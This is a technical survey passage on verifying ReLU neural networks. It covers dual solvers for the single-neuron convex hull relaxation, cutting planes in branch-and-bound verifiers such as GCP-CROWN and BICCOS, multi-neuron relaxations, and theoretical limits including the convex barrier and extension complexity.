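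The best multipliers give exactly the relaxation's bound, and gradient steps can search for them. The derivative of the bound with respect to a multiplier is the slack of its inequality at the current maximising point. Each step therefore raises the multipliers of violated inequalities, lowers the others, and resets any negative multiplier to 0. The verifier can stop after any step and still have a valid bound.

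One difficulty is the number of multipliers, which is 2¹⁰⁰ for a neuron with 100 inputs. De Palma and colleagues also could not simply add the hull's inequalities to the existing dual solvers for the triangle relaxation. Those solvers have a formula for the maximising point, but with the hull they would have to solve a linear program at every step, and in one case that program would be exponentially large.

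### Active Set: storing a few multipliers

Active Set treats almost all multipliers as 0 and stores only the rest:

1. Start with the multipliers of the big-M inequalities and improve them with gradient steps.
2. At the current maximising point, use the linear-time separation rule to find the most violated hull inequality for each neuron. Store a multiplier for it.
3. Take more gradient steps with the larger set, then go back to step 2.

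If the set never grows, the method is a dual solver for the big-M relaxation alone, and De Palma and colleagues also use it that way. When they tested the full method's bounds, they began with 500 big-M steps, then added two inequalities per neuron every 450 steps, up to a maximum of seven.

The inequalities differ from those a cutting-plane method would add, because the maximising point has every variable at an end of its interval, while the linear program's solution may lie in between. The choice of inequalities still matters, since the bounds were only marginally better than the triangle relaxation's when De Palma and colleagues picked the sets I at random. Adding inequalities every 300 or 600 steps instead of every 450 made little difference.

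Each addition requires storing which inputs belong to I for every neuron in a layer. Memory use and time per step grow in proportion to the number of additions, so the available memory limits how close the bound can get to the one the hull gives.

Convolutional layers also need special code, because each neuron has its own I, which makes the effective weights vary across positions in the image. De Palma and colleagues wrote a routine that, on their test networks, uses 16 to 64 times less memory and arithmetic than treating the layer as fully connected.

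### Saddle Point: storing only totals

Saddle Point can use all the multipliers without storing any of them individually. For one neuron, let β_I be the multiplier for the set I, let S be the sum of all the β_I, and let sᵢ be the sum over only those sets that contain input i. Multiplying each inequality by its β_I and adding them up gives

S·y ≤ Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ(xᵢ − L′ᵢ(1 − z)) + (bS + Σᵢ wᵢ(S − sᵢ)U′ᵢ)z

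Only n + 1 totals of the multipliers remain, S and one sᵢ for each input. The sᵢ can take any values between 0 and S. So, leaving aside tighter pre-activation bounds, a neuron's exponentially many multipliers can be replaced by n + 1 numbers, which is also the number of auxiliary variables in the extended formulation.

De Palma and colleagues compress this further by storing only four numbers per neuron, because the objective depends only on sums of these totals over a neuron's incoming or outgoing connections. Memory use then grows with the number of neurons but not with running time.

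The remaining task is to update the totals without touching exponentially many multipliers, and the Frank–Wolfe method does this. It requires a bounded set of allowed values, so De Palma and colleagues put a cap on S for each neuron. At every step, the method finds the best corner of the allowed set for the current gradient and moves part of the way towards it. A corner puts the whole cap on a single inequality and 0 on all the others. The best one uses the most violated inequality, which the separation rule finds. If γ is the step size, the new totals are

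(1 − γ) × old totals + γ × totals at the corner

The step size shrinks as the algorithm proceeds. Saddle Point moves x, y and z in the same way, towards the point that maximises the current objective.

If the best multipliers add up to more than a cap, Saddle Point's bound is still valid but looser than the hull's. A binary search could find large enough caps, but it would require running the algorithm several times. De Palma and colleagues instead set the caps from the initial multipliers.

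### Better bounds in a twentieth of the time

De Palma and colleagues tested the bounds in isolation on 2,567 CIFAR-10 images, using a network with ordinary training and ε = 5/255. For each image, they bounded the differences between the score of the correct class and the scores of the other nine. They compared their algorithms, running on one GPU, with Gurobi, running on four CPU cores. Gurobi solved the big-M relaxation, then solved it again with the most violated hull inequality added for each neuron.

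With 600 iterations, Active Set gave better bounds than Gurobi on average in about a twentieth of the time. Running 1,050 or 1,650 iterations improved the bounds considerably more and still took a fraction of Gurobi's time. Active Set also gave better bounds in less time on a CPU, so the GPU does not fully account for its advantage.

A dual bound cannot be tighter than the relaxation it comes from, so these results do not mean that Active Set went beyond the single-neuron hull. Active Set could use up to seven cuts per neuron, while Gurobi was limited to one because solving the programs repeatedly would have taken too long.

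Saddle Point gains little over the big-M dual when it runs for only a few iterations, but it catches up with Active Set as the number of iterations grows. Starting Saddle Point from a short run of Active Set gave tighter bounds on average than running Active Set alone for the same total time.

The benefit also depends on the network. On an MNIST network trained to be verifiable, Active Set needed 2,500 iterations instead of 600 to improve on Gurobi by a similar amount. The gap between the triangle's bound and Gurobi's bound with cuts was also smaller on this network, so the hull offered less improvement over the triangle.

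### From better bounds to more proofs

De Palma and colleagues then used the algorithms inside a branch-and-bound verifier on three CIFAR-10 networks, Base, Wide and Deep. Base has 3,172 ReLU neurons, and the other two have roughly twice as many each. Each network has 100 properties to verify, all true, with a limit of one hour per property. The benchmark's creators chose ε for each image by binary search to make the problem hard for a Gurobi-based verifier, so the benchmark favours methods with tight bounds.

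Average times count a timeout as 3,600 seconds. The first three methods in the table all use the BaBSR branching rule. The last one gives the whole problem to Gurobi as a mixed-integer program.

| Method | Base: time | Base: cases | Base: timeouts | Wide: timeouts | Deep: timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M dual | 827 s | 68,582 | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| Active Set, 100 iterations | 422 s | 9,472 | 7% | 3% | 2% |
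| Gurobi, one cut per neuron | 949 s | 1,572 | 15% | 6% | 2% |
| Mixed-integer solver with hull cuts | 3,228 s | 226 | 82% | 64% | 91% |

Active Set more than halved the timeouts on Base compared with the big-M dual, although each of its steps takes more computation. Gurobi's bounds with one cut per neuron also reduced timeouts, but they took so long to compute that the average time rose.

Mixed-integer solvers can do much better than the 82% result. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran Gurobi on the same benchmark with much tighter pre-activation bounds and without the special hull cuts, and only 3% of the Base properties timed out. Their computer had 16 cores rather than six, but such a large difference probably comes mostly from the bounds.

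### When a tighter bound takes longer

More than 100 iterations might help further, so the next table compares Active Set with three iteration budgets. In all runs, the verifier used the big-M dual for subproblems that looked easy.

| Iterations | Base: time | Base: cases | Wide: time | Wide: cases | Deep: time | Deep: cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 415 s | 10,449 | 163 s | 2,402 | 200 s | 2,710 |
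| 600 | 360 s | 4,806 | 181 s | 1,404 | 148 s | 1,062 |
| 1,650 | 463 s | 7,485 | 286 s | 1,635 | 251 s | 1,119 |

Going from 100 to 600 iterations cut the number of cases on every network, but on Wide the reduction was too small to make up for the extra work. With 1,650 iterations, verification was slower than with 100 on all three networks. Saddle Point also took longer on Base when iterations increased from 1,000 to 4,000, going from 382 to 435 seconds.

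Running 1,650 iterations led to more cases than running 600, which is odd because tighter bounds should settle cases sooner. The likely reason is that the rule for choosing between the two bounds selects the tight one less often when it takes more computation.

De Palma and colleagues call this rule stratified bounding. It estimates how many cases the verifier would still have to examine below the current one with each kind of bound. Suppose the loose bound is still a distance g from proving the property, and each split has been closing a distance i on average. Then about g/i further levels of splitting are necessary, and a complete tree of that depth has

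2^(g/i + 1) − 1

cases. If the tight bound was better than the loose one by Δ at the start of the search, it leaves only g − Δ to close, so the estimate becomes

2^((g − Δ)/i + 1) − 1

The verifier switches to the tight bound when the first estimate divided by the second exceeds the ratio of the two bounds' computing times. It then keeps the tight bound for all the cases below.

For example, let g = 2, i = 0.2 and Δ = 0.5. The loose bound would need about 2,047 cases and the tight one about 361, so the tight bound is worth using if it takes less than 5.7 times as long to compute. In deep trees the ratio is close to 2^(Δ/i), so the benefit depends on how much the tight bound improves on the loose one relative to the improvement from one more split. If splitting a neuron improves the bound as much as the tight relaxation does, the tight relaxation can at best halve the number of cases.

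Implementations of the rule should use a minimum of 1 for the second estimate, because the formula gives smaller and even negative values when Δ is larger than g, which happens for easy cases.

With 100 iterations, stratified bounding reduced the average time only slightly, from 422 to 415 seconds on Base and from 227 to 200 on Deep. It matters more for a general-purpose verifier, which also has to handle many easy properties.

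### How faster branching caught up

The same 300 properties later became a standard benchmark called oval20, so we can compare other improvements with the hull. The rows below come from the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. FSB is a newer rule for choosing which neuron to split. β-CROWN is a method that propagates bounds on a GPU, tunes the slopes of its bounding lines, and accounts for the neurons already split.

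| Relaxation and branching | Base: time | Base: cases | Base: timeouts | Wide: timeouts | Deep: timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, BaBSR | 808 s | 195,480 | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| Single-neuron hull (Active Set), BaBSR | 382 s | 12,005 | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| Triangle, FSB | 309 s | 38,239 | 7% | 4% | 0% |
| Triangle (β-CROWN), FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Triangle with general cuts (GCP-CROWN), FSB | 4 s | 2,581 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

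A better branching rule reduced the timeouts of a triangle-based verifier about as much as the hull did. β-CROWN then outperformed both, although it examined 17 times as many cases as Active Set on Base. Three timeouts account for 108 seconds of its 118-second average, so it solved the other 97 properties in about ten seconds on average. The comparisons are not controlled, because several rows come from earlier papers and the hardware improved in the meantime. But they show that a verifier can make up for a loose relaxation by examining cases quickly enough.

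The last row shows that cuts can still help a fast verifier. GCP-CROWN, which adds cuts but otherwise uses the same code and branching rule as β-CROWN, solved every property in the benchmark. However, its cuts come from a general-purpose solver and are not restricted to the hull of one neuron.

### Cuts of any kind in bound propagation

GCP-CROWN lets a fast propagation method use any linear inequality as a cut. A cut may involve pre-activations, outputs and on-off variables from any layers. Each cut has a multiplier β ≥ 0, and the method adds the cut's terms, scaled by β, to the linear function it passes backwards through the network.

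Propagation methods normally have no on-off variables, so Zhang and colleagues put them back. Suppose the backward pass reaches an unstable neuron whose output y has a coefficient c > 0. The method can replace c·y with a mixture of the two big-M bounds:

(c − π)·M⁺z + π·(f(x) − M⁻(1 − z))

Without cuts, the terms in z cancel if π = cM⁺/(M⁺ − M⁻), and the result is c times the triangle's upper line. A cut in which this z has coefficient q contributes −βqz, so the terms now cancel if

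π = (cM⁺ − βq) / (M⁺ − M⁻)

A cut on z tilts the triangle's upper line. If this value is below 0 or above c, the method uses the nearer bound and sets z to 0 or 1, whichever gives the larger value. Gradient steps then tune the multipliers along with the slopes.

The 2022 theorem mistakenly has a plus sign in front of the term for the cuts, which contradicts the lemma in its proof. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* restates the formula with the correct minus sign. With the plus sign, the terms in z do not cancel, and a program that drops them can return an invalid bound.

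The cuts come from the mixed-integer solver CPLEX, because Gurobi cannot export the ones it finds. Zhang and colleagues turn off branching in CPLEX and run it on the CPU to find cuts while the GPU runs branch and bound. Whenever new cuts arrive, the verifier adds them to all open cases. It examines the easiest cases first, so that the harder ones can use cuts that arrive later.

On oval21, a harder benchmark, the best tool in the 2021 competition verified 11 of 30 properties. GCP-CROWN verified 23 according to the paper's results table, or 22 according to its text.

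Zhang and colleagues examined the 39 class comparisons in oval21 that their fast bound could not settle. CPLEX produced 65,647 cuts for them, an average of 1,683 per comparison. Before any branching, the cuts settled four comparisons and improved the average bound from −2.54 to about −2.03, where 0 would have been enough for a proof. Most of the gain therefore came from applying the cuts in every subproblem of the search.

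### Are the hull inequalities among these cuts?

Of the 65,647 cuts, 65,301 involve more than one layer, but these could still be hull inequalities, which also link a neuron's output to the outputs of the previous layer. More informatively, all but 450 of the cuts contain at least one network input. A hull inequality for a neuron beyond the first hidden layer contains none, unless the solver has rewritten an always-on neuron in terms of its inputs.

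So, as written, very few of the cuts can be hull inequalities for deeper neurons. Some may be hull inequalities for first-layer neurons, but Zhang and colleagues do not classify the cuts by type, so this remains an open question.

### Cuts from finished cases

CPLEX becomes too slow on large networks and may not return any cuts before the time limit. BICCOS, which learns cuts from cases the search has already settled, doesn't need such a solver.

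These cuts are nearly useless in their plain form. Suppose the search splits neuron 1 and then, where neuron 1 is off, splits neuron 3. Settling the case in which both are off gives the cut z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1, which means that at least one of them is on. But every case in the other half of the tree already has z₁ = 1, so it satisfies the cut automatically.

BICCOS therefore tries to shorten each cut. It tentatively removes the splits that improved the bound least and recomputes the bound. If the case can still be proved with only neuron 3 fixed off, the cut becomes z₃ = 1, which does restrict the other half of the tree. BICCOS repeats this until the proof fails. It also combines cuts where possible. For example, z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 and z₁ − z₂ ≤ 0 together force z₁ to be 0.

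BICCOS examines the cases with the fewest splits first, because they give the shortest cuts. It can also grow several small trees before the main search, each with different splits, since a cut from one tree is valid in all the others.

In the BICCOS experiments, all three methods in the table used the same branch-and-bound code and branching rule, so the comparison isolates the effect of the cuts. The table shows how many properties each method verified, and the last column counts the properties with no known counterexample.

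| Benchmark | No cuts (β-CROWN) | Cuts from CPLEX (GCP-CROWN) | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, 2022 | 70 | 69 | 72 | 95 |
| CIFAR-100, 2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet, 2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

On the small oval22 networks, cuts settled six of the nine properties that β-CROWN had left open. On the larger CIFAR-100 networks, they settled only six of 49, and the cuts from CPLEX gave no benefit. Fast branching contributes most to verifying large networks, and cuts help a little.

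The default version of BICCOS also uses cuts from CPLEX when the network is small enough. On oval22, the learned cuts alone verified 22 properties and the CPLEX cuts verified 25, so the two kinds complement each other.

Growing several trees gave mixed results. On the hardest CIFAR-10 network, it raised the share of images verified from 52% to 52.5%. (The text reports 54.5%, but the results table lists that figure for the default version.) On oval22 and the 2024 CIFAR-100 benchmark, it slightly reduced the number of properties verified.

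### What the leading verifiers use

Researchers compare verification tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers seven tools and 25 benchmarks. A tool earned 10 points for each correct answer within the time limit and lost 150 for each wrong one, with no bonus for speed. α,β-CROWN came first, as it had every year since 2021, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

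The α,β-CROWN team lists GCP-CROWN and BICCOS among the tool's components, along with fast bound propagation and branch and bound. For smaller networks, the tool also uses a mixed-integer solver with tight pre-activation bounds. NeuralSAT learns from conflicts between neuron states, as solvers for logic problems do. PyRAT and CORA, which came fourth, enclose the possible outputs in zonotopes, which are symmetric polyhedra that are easy to pass through a layer.

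None of the seven teams mentions inequalities from the single-neuron hull. Their descriptions are short and might leave out a minor component, but the leading tools clearly do not rely on the hull. In 2021, a tool called OVAL tied for the most properties verified on oval21. Zhang and colleagues trace it to two papers by De Palma and co-authors, one of them on Active Set. OVAL did not take part in 2025.

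Clip-and-Verify, by Zhou and colleagues, was the new component of α,β-CROWN in 2025. It uses linear constraints to cut away the part of a case that the verifier has already settled, then tightens the bounds on neurons over what is left. Zhou and colleagues report that this more than halved both the problem size and the running time in proofs that a controller keeps a system stable. The improvement comes from shrinking the boxes rather than tightening the relaxation over a given box.

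The ranking may have changed since then. In February 2026, Ben Wooding invited entries for the seventh competition on the field's mailing list, *vnn-list*.

It also remains unclear whether hull inequalities would still help a fast verifier, because the GCP-CROWN and BICCOS experiments do not add them to β-CROWN with everything else unchanged. GCP-CROWN could use them, since it accepts any linear inequality and the separation rule takes little computation. The closest evidence is the oval20 comparison, but the hull-based verifier and the faster one differ in branching rule, code and hardware as well as in relaxation.

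## What a hull of one neuron cannot prove

A verifier that uses the exact hull of every neuron still cannot prove some true properties, even with unlimited time to solve the linear program. Papers disagree about where this limit lies, partly because they use "single-neuron relaxation" to mean two different things.

### Two relaxations under one name

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks Under Convex Relaxations*, call the triangle the "most precise single-neuron relaxation". They treat a ReLU as a function of its pre-activation alone and class methods that consider several inputs of a neuron together as multi-neuron relaxations. By contrast, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues use "single-neuron" in their paper's title to refer to the hull over all of a neuron's inputs.

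The maximum of two numbers shows how much the difference matters. One neuron computes it:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

On the unit square, the pre-activation x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle's upper line is y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The output x₂ + y is then at most (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at (1, 1). The single-neuron hull has the upper bounds y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ 1 − x₂. The second gives x₂ + y ≤ 1, which is exact. The hull gives an exact bound for this network on every box, because the output is linear in x and y.

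Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2026), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, extend the example to d inputs by nesting, as in max(max(x₁, x₂), x₃). They let each hull use every linear relation already known between the neuron's inputs, which is necessary here. The second neuron reads y₁, x₂ and x₃, each between 0 and 1. The hull over that cube again gives an upper bound of 1.5, because the cube allows y₁ = x₂ = 1, which would make max(x₁, x₂) equal to 2. Putting y₁ and x₂ in one group, with the bound y₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 from the first neuron's hull, lowers the upper bound to 1.

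### What the theorem about max covers

Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs makes the triangle relaxation exact on every box. The exact bounds are easy to find without the relaxation. The maximum never falls when an input rises, so its smallest and largest values on a box are at two of the corners.

The proof starts from a point on the line x₁ = x₂ near which every ReLU either keeps its state or switches exactly on that line. In a small enough square around this point, a single ReLU of x₁ − x₂ plus a linear term can replace the whole network without loosening the triangle bound. The only network of this form that computes the maximum is the one above, and its bound is too high by half the side of the square.

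The theorem also holds for every looser method, including interval arithmetic and DeepPoly. It does not extend to the single-neuron hull, which handles max exactly, or to functions of one input. Baader and colleagues show that every convex piecewise linear function of one input can be represented by a network for which the triangle relaxation is exact.

The words "on every box" are easy to lose in a summary. For one known box, a network can cap its own output. On the unit square,

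1 − max(0, 1 − x₂ − max(0, x₁ − x₂))

also computes the maximum, and the triangle bounds it by exactly 1, because the outer ReLU is never negative. On the smaller square from 0 to 0.5, the cap has no effect and the bound is 0.75 instead of 0.5. Someone who builds the cap has to know the right bound already, so this is no help in verification, but it does mean that the theorem says nothing about a single fixed box.

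### Several neurons at once

A joint hull covers k neurons of a layer together. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (2019), introduced such hulls for ReLUs under the name k-ReLU. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and two neurons:

y₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

y₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The property to prove is y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ 4. The triangle relaxation gives only 5. The joint hull adds one inequality,

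y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 + x₁

and this brings the bound down to 4, the true maximum.

The single-neuron hulls prove this property too. They contain y₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and y₂ ≤ 1 − x₂, so y₁ + 2y₂ is at most 3 − x₂, which is at most 4. The two methods differ on y₁ + y₂ − x₁. Its true maximum is 1, and the joint inequality gives exactly this bound, but the single-neuron hulls allow 2, at x = (0, 0) with y₁ = y₂ = 1. As with the pair max(0, x) and max(0, −x), the two neurons use different mixtures of inputs to reach this point. The first uses half of (1, 1) and half of (−1, −1), and the second uses half of (1, −1) and half of (−1, 1).

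The joint hull is tighter than the two single-neuron hulls together only because the pre-activations are related. Here each ranges from −2 to 2, but their absolute values never add up to more than 2. If they could take every combination of values in these ranges, the joint hull would be the Cartesian product of the two triangles.

k-ReLU does not replace the hull over a neuron's inputs either. Mao and colleagues point out that the max network has only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU reduces to the triangle relaxation and the bound stays at 1.5 for every k.

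### Keeping joint hulls small

To build a joint hull for a group of k neurons, Singh and colleagues first bound the sums and differences of the neurons' pre-activations, using every combination of the coefficients −1, 0 and 1. They then intersect this region with each on-off combination of the neurons and take the convex hull of the pieces, in a space with two dimensions per neuron, one for its pre-activation and one for its output. The table shows how the work grows, and its last column gives the number of possible groups in a layer of 100 neurons.

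| k | Constraints on the pre-activations | On-off combinations | Dimensions | Possible groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4,950 |
| 3 | 26 | 8 | 6 | 161,700 |
| 4 | 80 | 16 | 8 | 3,921,225 |
| 5 | 242 | 32 | 10 | 75,287,520 |
| 100 | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 200 | 1 |

Computing the hull of even one piece can take time exponential in the number of dimensions. Singh and colleagues' verifier kPoly, which verified about as many images as hull cuts did, therefore divides a layer's neurons into separate groups. It groups neurons with large triangles together, since a joint hull can tighten their relaxations most. It computes exact joint hulls for groups of two or three neurons, and for larger groups it combines the hulls of smaller subsets.

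On a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons, the box around the possible outputs had a volume of 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with triangles, 5.1 × 10⁷ with pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ with triples. The volumes differ so much partly because the box has ten dimensions, one per digit. The geometric mean of its side lengths fell from about 29 to 5.9 and then 3.5, so most of the improvement came from switching from triangles to pairs.

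*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) lets the groups overlap, typically with three to five neurons in each, and accepts a slightly larger region than the exact joint hull. It splits a group's input region wherever a pre-activation changes sign, bounds the outputs on each part, and joins the parts again in steps of low dimension. Joining takes the most computation. The hull of two polyhedra is easy to compute from their corners, but converting the corners back into inequalities is NP-hard in general. PRIMA's approximate conversion takes polynomial time, which lets it process up to a hundred times more groups. It verified up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks and handled a driving network with over 100,000 neurons within a few minutes.

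Later work has reduced the computation needed for the approximation. *ReLU Hull Approximation* (Ma, Li and Bai, 2024) keeps the ReLU's own linear pieces as the lower faces of the region and builds upper faces next to them, instead of computing a hull and then simplifying it. Inside PRIMA, this cut the number of constraints for the linear-programming solver by up to half, with comparable or better results. The method is efficient up to about four dimensions. *Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions* (Ma, Wang and Bai, 2025) reaches eight dimensions in ten seconds, covers other activation functions, and verifies up to 20 more samples than PRIMA on a benchmark of 100.

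Multi-neuron methods must also choose which neurons to group. *Boosting Multi Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification* (2023) chooses groups by estimating the volume of each candidate's hull, which avoids long computations of hulls that turn out to be redundant. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) adds PRIMA's constraints to an exact search.

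### Even the exact hull of every layer is not enough

Larger groups give tighter bounds, so the natural limit is the joint hull of a whole layer. Mao and colleagues ask whether a verifier that had this hull for every layer could prove everything. It could not, and a network with two inputs between −1 and 1 is enough to show it:

u₁ = max(0, −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

output = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

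Two ReLUs in the second layer compute each absolute value, since |a| = max(0, a) + max(0, −a).

The pairs (u₁, u₂) that the first layer can produce fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes that run along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). On this set the output is never below 1. But the tips of the spikes average to (1, 1), where the output would be 0. Any convex set that contains both tips contains (1, 1) too, and the second layer's relaxation has to accept every point that the first layer's relaxation passes on. The lower bound is therefore at most 0, against a true minimum of 1. (It is exactly 0, because the output is a sum of ReLU outputs and the relaxation knows that none of them is negative.)

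The general proof splits a network into two halves. Constraints on later layers cannot remove points from an earlier layer, because each relaxation must be valid on the whole set it receives. The lower bound therefore cannot exceed the minimum of the second half over the convex hull of the first half's outputs. If the second half attains that minimum only at points the first half never reaches, the bound is below the network's true minimum.

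Multiplying the output weights makes the error as large as one likes, but this shows little by itself because it scales the true outputs too. Mao and colleagues also construct networks for which the computed output interval is wider than the true one by any chosen factor.

Relaxing several consecutive layers together doesn't help in the worst case either. Even if each hull covers half of the layers, or any other fixed fraction below the whole, Mao and colleagues can insert dummy layers that pass their values on unchanged until no hull spans both halves of the network. They call this limit the "universal convex barrier". It also applies to the single-neuron hull, because that hull is looser than the layer hull.

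The theorem assumes an adversary can choose the network after seeing the relaxation, and it does not show how often trained networks behave this way. It also requires more than one hidden layer, because with only one, the output is linear in that layer's variables and the layer hull is exact.

### Carrying the inputs forward

Mao and colleagues pair this with a positive theorem. For every network and every input polytope, there is a second network that computes the same function there and for which the layer hulls give exact bounds. Their construction keeps the original network and adds one neuron per network input to every hidden layer. Each added neuron passes its input on unchanged, using

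xᵢ = max(0, xᵢ − Lᵢ) + Lᵢ

A network with d inputs thus needs d extra neurons per hidden layer, a polynomial number. According to the proof, the last hidden layer now contains x itself, so the relaxation of that layer must give the convex hull of the whole function.

The two-input example refutes this last step. With copies of x₁ and x₂ in the first layer, the inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) still produce the two tips, (2, 0) and (0, 2). The layer hull therefore contains their average, in which the copies equal (−1, 0) and u is (1, 1). The true u at (−1, 0) is (0.5, 0.5), but no layer hull excludes (1, 1), so the lower bound stays at 0. Applying the argument about two halves to the enlarged network gives the same result.

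The theorem as worded is nevertheless true, by the capping trick. If a network's true output F lies between m and M, then

M − max(0, M − m − max(0, F − m))

equals F, and even interval arithmetic bounds it exactly. Two extra neurons are enough, but choosing m and M requires the answer to the verification problem. The theorem is thus about which functions suitable networks can represent. Mao and colleagues themselves say that it does not directly yield a practical algorithm.

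The failed construction copies inputs, as the extended formulation of a neuron does, but it fails because its forwarded copies hold only the average input. The extended formulation ties each share of the input to one state of the neuron. Once the hull has mixed the points, it no longer pairs (−1, −1) with (2, 0) or (−1, 1) with (0, 2). Preserving these pairs requires a separate copy of the inputs for every case, as in Balas's construction for a whole network.

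### One case for each activation pattern

The cases are the network's activation patterns, meaning which neurons are on and which are off. The two-input example has six neurons and so 64 conceivable patterns, but only six of them cover a nonzero area of the input space. An extended formulation with six copies of the inputs would give the exact minimum of 1.

Branch and bound often needs fewer cases than there are patterns. In the same example, splitting only the two first-layer neurons gives four cases, and in each, even the triangle relaxation proves that the output is at least 1.

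Mao and colleagues argue that a verifier needs at least as many cases as there are patterns if it bounds each case with a single-neuron relaxation. Their example is the nested maximum of d inputs, which has 2^(d−1) patterns, while the layer hulls need no splitting. But the exponential count depends on the order of the splits. It is right for a verifier that starts with the first neuron, while one that starts with the last needs only d cases. When the last neuron is off, the output is x_d and the case is settled. When it is on, the maximum of d − 1 inputs remains, and the verifier can split that in the same way.

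No ordering rule is likely to work so well on every network, because the general problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. For any graph, such a network can take an input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each vertex i and output the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges. This function is convex, so it has a maximum at a corner of the cube, where every input is 0 or 1 and the output is the number of edges between vertices at 0 and vertices at 1. Finding the maximum is therefore the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard. The exact hull of the network's input-output pairs has the same maximum output, so optimising over the exact hull is NP-hard too.

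The single-neuron hulls give no useful bound on this network's output. With all inputs at 0.5, they allow every edge to contribute 1, so the bound is always the number of edges. For a triangle, the bound is 3, while the true maximum is 2.

Minimising the same output would be easy. A linear program would need only the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ f(x), because raising a neuron's output above its true value would never lower the objective.

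### Networks with no short exact description

NP-hardness concerns computing time, so it does not rule out a short description of the exact hull that is hard to find. The extension complexity of a polyhedron is the smallest number of inequalities in any extended formulation of it, regardless of the number of auxiliary variables. For a single-neuron hull, it is between 2n and 4n + 2.

Auxiliary variables allow a compact exact description of one neuron's convex hull, but the joint hull of a layer can need exponentially many inequalities even with them. Take the max-cut network for a complete graph. For any inputs in the cube, the list of values |xᵢ − xⱼ| is a weighted average of the lists at the cube's corners, so the layer's joint hull projects onto the cut polytope, the convex hull of all cuts of the graph. Fiorini and colleagues (2015) proved that this polytope has exponential extension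 complexity, which means that any exact linear description of it needs exponentially many inequalities, however many auxiliary variables are added.

Hertrich and Loho (2024), in *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations*, use extension complexity for a different purpose, to find how large a network must be. Given the objective c of a linear program over a polytope P, their networks output the optimal value. Suppose a network has negative weights only on its direct connections from the inputs, and each unit outputs the larger of two linear functions. Requiring each unit's value to be at least as large as both functions turns the network into a linear program with two inequalities per unit. Hertrich and Loho conclude that the extension complexity of P is at most twice the number of units.

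This gives strong lower bounds on network size. Edmonds's algorithm finds the heaviest matching (a set of edges with no shared vertices) in a graph in polynomial time, but the matching polytope has exponential extension complexity. Any network of this restricted kind that computes the weight of the heaviest matching must therefore be exponentially large.

Ordinary networks can also subtract, which breaks the argument. Hertrich and Loho show that an ordinary network amounts to the difference between two linear programs, and they asked whether that is ever a real advantage. *Two Linear Programs are Better than One* (Black, Hertrich and colleagues, October 2026) shows that the advantage can be exponential. For even n, the paper's polytope Pₙ represents all graphs on n vertices that have a connected component with an odd number of vertices. Its extension complexity is at least exponential in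 n, 2^Ω(n), but a network whose size is proportional to n⁸ neurons computes the optimal value over it. The network finds the lightest cut between every two vertices, sorts these values for each vertex, alternately adds and subtracts them, and takes the smallest result.

The same network's single output is a convex function of c that doubles when c doubles. If we take the network's exact input-output hull over a box around 0, extend it upwards and then scale it, we get the whole region above the function, with two more inequalities. By a result of Hertrich and Loho, that region has the same extension complexity as Pₙ. So even a single-output network of polynomial size can have an exact hull that needs exponentially many inequalities, however many auxiliary variables are used. Unlike the hardness result, this does not depend on P ≠ NP.

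Black and colleagues prove that, for almost all matroids (structures that generalise linear independence), any ReLU network that computes the weight of the heaviest basis must be exponentially large, even with subtraction. It is still unknown whether a polynomial-size network can compute the heaviest matching, even for bipartite graphs.

### Sums of squares

Relaxations do not have to be linear. The ReLU y = max(0, v) is equivalent to

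y ≥ 0, y ≥ v and y(y − v) = 0

which turns verification into a problem about polynomials. To prove that an output never exceeds γ, a verifier can write γ minus the output as a sum of squares, plus further sums of squares multiplied by the inequalities and arbitrary polynomials multiplied by the equations. Every term is then zero or positive wherever the constraints hold. A semidefinite program can search for such an expression once the degree has a limit. At order 2, the limit is degree 4. Higher orders give tighter bounds, but the programs grow quickly.

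In July 2026, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, proved that order 2 already gives the exact maximum for certain networks with one hidden layer. Their conditions are these:

- The inputs lie in a box.
- Each unstable neuron shares inputs with at most one other unstable neuron.
- Where two neurons share inputs, both depend on them through the same weighted sum, up to a factor.
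- In such a pair, each neuron's private inputs can switch it on or off whatever the shared inputs are.
- The objective satisfies a further condition that lets the problem split into these small blocks.

Earlier results by the same researchers covered a single neuron, an ellipsoidal input set, and layers in which no two neurons share an input.

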